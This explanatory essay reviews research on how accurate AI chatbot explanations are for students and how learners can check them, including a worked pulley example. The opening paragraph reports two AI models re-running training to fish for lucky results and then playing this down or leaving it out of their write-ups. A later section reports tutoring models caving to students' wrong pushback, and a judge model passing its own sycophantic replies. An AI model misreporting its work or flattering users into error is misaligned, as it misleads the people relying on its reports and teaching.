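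A language model sometimes detects a problem and leaves it out of its answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training language models. When they made little progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Both recognised in their working that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the network that happened to score well. It mentioned these runs only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its own out entirely. Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion, but anyone who read only the write-ups would have had little or no warning of the problem.

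## What learners get from the explanations, and how to check one

A student with a chatbot's explanation is in much the same position as someone who has only those write-ups, though the student usually knows less about the subject. Published error rates range from about one in 700 messages to two in five explanations, mainly because the tasks differ so much.

### Errors in the explanations

The lowest error rate comes from an AI tutor that already had the answers. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested LearnLM, a language model tuned for teaching, on pupils aged 13 to 15 who had got a maths question wrong. The software gave LearnLM the question, the pupil's answer and a description of the misconception behind it. Human tutors approved or changed every message before the pupil saw it. A later review found five factual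 errors in 3,617 drafts, but it covered only the quarter that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any error they let through.

A language model can give a flawed explanation even when it has the correct answers. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, checked 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam in January 2024. GPT-4 had been given the lecturers' solutions, but about 7% of the feedback contained an error. Some errors were small technical slips, and others would have misled a student about a concept. The researchers counted anything likely to confuse a beginner as an error, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

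When language models have to find the answer themselves, the results depend on the problem. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 unpublished problems in graduate microeconomics and asked for complete explanations, which a separate language model graded. The final answer was right 62% of the time and the reasoning 58% of the time, but the answer followed from the reasoning in 86% of replies. At least 28% of the explanations therefore had wrong reasoning that still led logically to the answer, and a reader who checked only whether the steps follow from each other would accept them.

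Akimitsu also gave each problem a short extra passage that looked relevant but wasn't. The share of sound reasoning fell to 46%, while the share of coherent replies barely changed. The language models also tended to rate these problems as easier than the originals. These results are averages over strong and weak models, and the best model got 83% of the original problems right.

Newer language models can do well on standard physics material. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They traced many apparent errors to faulty questions or marking, and found that the language models scored close to the maximum on leading tests.

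Language models can still get conceptual questions wrong. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) used 21 questions on relativity in classical mechanics. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, the larger Gemini 3 Pro 89%, and GPT-5.2 about 85% when it reasoned first. GPT-5.2 got a question about a pendulum in free fall right only 60% of the time. On another question, the language models tended to choose the same wrong option, while students' mistakes were spread over several.

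*ChemExplain* (2026) found that in 71% of GPT-5.4's 140 errors on explanatory chemistry questions, the model attributed a result to the wrong cause. For 125 of the 140 questions it missed, at least five of eight chemists had answered correctly, so unclear questions were not the main reason for the errors.

A vague question can also cause errors. When researchers gave a chatbot a vague version of a mechanics problem, its solution left out part of the rotational energy and contained numerical mistakes, according to *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (2026). A learner who doesn't yet know which details matter is likely to ask vague questions.

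### Errors about the student

A tutor also has to work out what the student has misunderstood. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) had four commercial chatbots reply to students who had made mistakes, and scored the replies with an automated judge.

| Chatbot | Notices a mistake | Locates it | Gives useful guidance | Gives a clear next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 73% | 86% | 47% |
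| ChatGPT 5.5 Instant | 98% | 76% | 90% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 78% | 90% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99% | 78% | 91% | 54% |

The chatbots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but failed to locate the error about a quarter of the time. Naming the misconception behind a mistake may be even harder. The best of the small open language models in *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) picked the right misconception from a list of 55 only about 55% of the time. The model best at noticing mistakes was the worst at diagnosing them.

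Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, compared diagnoses by GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 with those of two researchers. They used 100 moments from recorded maths lessons in which a pupil had run into trouble. Each rater chose one of five kinds of difficulty, such as a wrong idea or a slip in carrying out the right method, or marked the evidence as too thin to tell. Cohn and colleagues measured agreement by Cohen's kappa:

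κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ measures agreement beyond chance. If two raters agree on 70% of cases and chance alone would give 25%, κ is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. The language models scored between 0.52 and 0.60 against the researchers' final labels, but between 0.76 and 0.78 against each other. All three models tended to diagnose misconceptions that weren't there. In one case, they diagnosed a gap in understanding even though the recording cut out before the pupil finished. They recognised only 40% of the cases with too little evidence for a diagnosis.

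The researchers had agreed with each other at only 0.59 before they discussed their differences, so people find the task hard too. But the result still means that a second chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right. Both could mistake a pupil's calculation slip for a failure to understand fractions.

Misconceptions that lead to right answers are rarer, so false warnings can outnumber correct ones even when a model detects most of the misconceptions. In *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash detected 70.5% of 61 such cases and wrongly flagged 8.9% of 2,221 students whose reasoning was sound. That is about 43 correct warnings and 198 false ones, so only about 18% of the warnings were correct.

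Some tutors also give in when a student insists on a mistake. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with simulated students who stated a misconception, heard the correction and then pushed back. Some students named an unusual setting in which their claim might hold, some appealed to an authority, and some wanted to avoid embarrassment. Both models gave in about 14% of the time. The rate was highest in chemistry (17.5%) and economics (16.9%) and lowest in biology (10.4%).

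The true rate may be higher. People checked 98 replies on which two automated judges had agreed, and found 10 that gave way even though both judges had passed them. If the judges were wrong as often in the other cases where they agreed, the overall rate is above 20%. One of the judges was GPT-5.2, which passed all 322 of its own replies that people marked as giving way.

Students can sway a model's answer just by mentioning one, without insisting on it. *The Yes-Bot Problem* (2025) reports that five language models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer, and rose by as much when the student mentioned the right one. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) suggests that encouraging the student takes priority over being correct. Someone who wants to check an answer should therefore ask the question without giving their own answer first.

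### How well readers spot the errors

Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation for each question, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

People who saw the usual explanations rated the answers too highly, especially on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may account for some of that, because chatbots do better on most everyday questions than they did on these. But it can't explain why people were so bad at telling which answers were right. Their ratings had an AUC of only about 0.6, well below that of the models' internal confidence, which people couldn't see.

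In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded and how long its explanation was. Each answer came with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence in the answer rose with the stated confidence, as it should. It also rose with the length of the explanation, even though long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones any better than the statement of confidence alone.

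Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the language model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. People's estimates came closer to the truth, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most people had no specialist knowledge, so they could learn that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. When they overruled the language model, they were right 33% of the time, while it was right on 39% of the same questions.

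Learners also miss errors even when they have the means to check. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and planted factual errors in its replies. The 177 participants could use an online textbook and a search engine, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while those who encountered none got 60% to 66%. Some participants checked a reply only if it clashed with what they already knew, which doesn't help a beginner.

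The same team (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) later tested two changes to the chatbot in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. They found that shorter replies helped people notice faulty logic. A chatbot that always sounded unsure led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but had mixed effects on learning. People can't tell from a warning on every reply which ones to check, whereas the wording in Steyvers and colleagues' estimate varied with the risk of error.

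Readers can also be too suspicious. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), 20 physics students got solutions from ChatGPT or Gemini that the researchers found entirely correct. None accepted the solution as valid on first reading, and 12 had trouble following the mathematics. Evidently, the easier an explanation is to follow, the more likely people are to believe it.

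### Why a clear explanation feels like understanding

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's experiments with zippers and can openers suggest one reason readers don't check explanations. People overestimated how well they understood such devices until they had to write out how the devices worked. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have since found this "illusion of explanatory depth" in experts and children as well as in adult novices.

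People who had never tried to explain how a zipper works had no reason to notice the steps they didn't know. A chatbot writes out those steps, so readers can skip the exercise that would show them what they don't understand. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also think they know something when they could easily get it from a search engine or an AI.

*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* similarly argues that viewers mistake understanding what happens for understanding the mechanism behind it. Someone who has watched a load rise on a hoist might feel they know why the rope is easy to pull. None of this work tested chatbots, but it suggests that learners could easily check their understanding by closing the chat and writing the explanation from memory.

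### What students can do afterwards

The best test of an explanation's value is what students can do later without help. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with Turkish high-school students practising mathematics, described in The Hechinger Report. Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without a chatbot, but scored 17% lower on a test they took alone. A third group used a version that gave hints and withheld the answers. They solved 127% more practice problems correctly than students without a chatbot, and did about as well as them on the test.

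Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) got a better result in undergraduate physics, where students learned more from an AI tutor given worked solutions than from a class. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which reports a trial in school science, notes that there is still little evidence from ordinary school lessons.

The largest trial so far is *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), which followed 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The researchers helped instructors build whatever AI tools they thought would suit their students, and randomly chose which classes got the tools first. The instructors made practice generators, role-playing exercises and tutors that asked questions, among other things.

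| Study | Help | Result while help was available | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more problems right | Test scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more problems right | About the same as no chatbot |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Written hint | 65% corrected their mistake | 56% right on the next topic |
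| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Human tutor | 91% corrected their mistake | 61% right on the next topic |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | LearnLM, with a human tutor checking | 93% corrected their mistake | 66% right on the next topic |
| Li and colleagues | Tools that instructors designed | Not measured | Exam scores 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations higher |

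A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would put an average student ahead of about 62% of similar students who didn't have the tools. The estimate is uncertain, and the trial was too small to show which tools worked. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic is even less certain. With 165 students, the difference could plausibly be anything from 1 point in the human tutors' favour to 12 points in LearnLM's.

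Accuracy alone doesn't explain these results, because Bastani's two groups both used GPT-4. Students who got hints still had to solve the problem themselves. Most of the instructors in Li and colleagues' trial likewise had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined many earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. The review suggests that the tasks rarely needed the newer versions' added capabilities.

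Results from everyday use look more like those of Bastani's first group. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a study of ALEKS, an online maths platform with millions of users. Before ChatGPT, students who had practised on it got about 80% of word problems right in supervised placement tests, but afterwards this fell to about 60%. Their results on graphing problems, which are much harder to paste into a chatbot, did not fall. The researchers couldn't see whether students were using chatbots, but few other causes would affect one kind of problem but not the other.

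### Which checks the three views suggest

If a language model answers from an internal model, its answers about one hoist should fit together. A learner can check this by changing one part of the hoist and seeing whether all the answers change to match, or by asking what would happen if someone removed a part. A language model that answers this way is most likely to be wrong about the details of the particular hoist, so it helps to ask it first to restate which rope runs over which pulley and where each end is tied.

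If the model relies on many narrow rules, the standard textbook question is the least useful test, because the rules work best there. Better tests are a case that textbooks seldom cover, or the same problem with its superficial details changed. Renaming two inputs was enough to correct Gemma's explanation of a computer function, and Akimitsu's irrelevant passages had the opposite effect. Consulting an outside source also matters most if the model works this way, since a wrong rule can give consistent answers.

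If internal models come in degrees, the check should match what the learner wants to do. A learner who only has to label a diagram can ask the chatbot to name the parts, but one who is about to lift an engine should ask what happens when the arrangement changes. A correct diagram is only weak evidence that the chatbot will answer that question correctly.

Whichever of these views is right, asking again in a new chat is useful mostly when the answers differ. KQED describes a 2024 study in which researchers asked ChatGPT the same statistics questions repeatedly and compared the answers. This cut its error rate from 29% to 13%, which still left many errors. The language models Akimitsu tested usually repeated their answers over five attempts, even though about half of their answers to problems with an irrelevant passage were wrong. He set the models to choose the most likely words each time,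 which would have made their answers vary less than the ones a chatbot user gets.

A textbook is a more independent check than another answer from the same system. Language models sometimes invent sources (Choi and Smith, 2026, *Where LLMs Fail*), so if the chatbot supplies the reference, the learner has to open it.

### Checking an explanation of pulleys

Suppose a chatbot explains that each movable pulley on a single rope halves the force needed to lift a load. A learner who tested this rule with one or two pulleys would find no error. With three, the rule gives an eighth of the load's weight, but the correct answer is a sixth. A useful check therefore needs a case where the right explanation and a likely wrong one give different answers.

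The learner also needs some way to tell which answer is right. The length of the rope provides one. To raise the load by a metre, each of the six stretches of rope that hold it up has to get a metre shorter, so the person has to pull in six metres of rope. Friction aside,

pull × length of rope pulled in = load × height raised

So the pull must be a sixth of the load. If the chatbot says an eighth and also says six metres, its answers contradict each other. If it says an eighth and eight metres, the answers are consistent but both wrong, and to find the error the learner would have to count the stretches in a drawing or build the hoist from string and cotton reels.

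Learners can also test whether an explanation gets a part's role right by removing that part. For example, a rope might run from the ceiling, under a movable pulley carrying the load, up over a fixed pulley and down to the learner's hand. If the learner removes the fixed pulley and pulls upwards instead, the force needed is still half the load's weight, because the fixed pulley only changed the direction of the pull. An explanation in which every pulley reduces the force needed would wrongly predict a harder pull.

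Some invented figures show how much a check like this is worth. Suppose 85% of a chatbot's explanations of pulleys are right. Right ones pass the check 95% of the time, and wrong ones pass 40% of the time. For 400 explanations, that gives:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right explanations | 323 | 17 | 340 |
| Wrong explanations | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 347 | 53 | 400 |
| Share that are right | 93% | 32% | 85% |

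In symbols, for an explanation that passes,

P(right | pass) = (0.85 × 0.95) / (0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.40) ≈ 0.93

A pass raises the learner's trust only from 85% to 93%, while a failure lowers it to 32%, so about a third of the explanations that fail are still right. The chatbot may have explained the principle correctly and then misapplied it, as language models did with definitions in Mancoridis and colleagues' tests, or the learner may have made a mistake. A learner whose check fails therefore has reason to consult a textbook before believing the opposite.

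### Where the checks fail

The arithmetic holds only if the learner can recognise a wrong answer to the check. If they notice only 15% of wrong answers, about the share Stevens News reports for the planted errors, then wrong explanations pass 85% of the time, and a pass raises trust from 85% to only 86%. People who know least about a subject therefore gain least from testing an explanation themselves, unless they can measure something or look up the answer.

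How much a learner can trust an explanation that passes a check also depends on the subject. If only 58% of explanations are right, as in Akimitsu's economics problems, one that passes the same check, with the invented pass rates, would have about a 77% chance of being right, so a learner needs more than one check in a difficult subject.

A second check helps only if it can catch mistakes the first one missed. If it is as good as the first and independent of it, an explanation that passes both is right about 97% of the time. If it tests the same thing, as when a learner who has already tried a third pulley just makes the load heavier, every explanation that passed the first check will also pass the second, and the figure stays at 93%. Asking another company's chatbot helps, but less than an independent check would, because language models tend to share mistakes.

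Students can't check some explanations by calculating or building something. A chatbot's account of why the Roman Republic fell implies no result that a student could measure, and if the student asks what would have happened had one event gone differently, nobody can verify the answer. The student can still check the dates, ask which historians disagree and read one of them.
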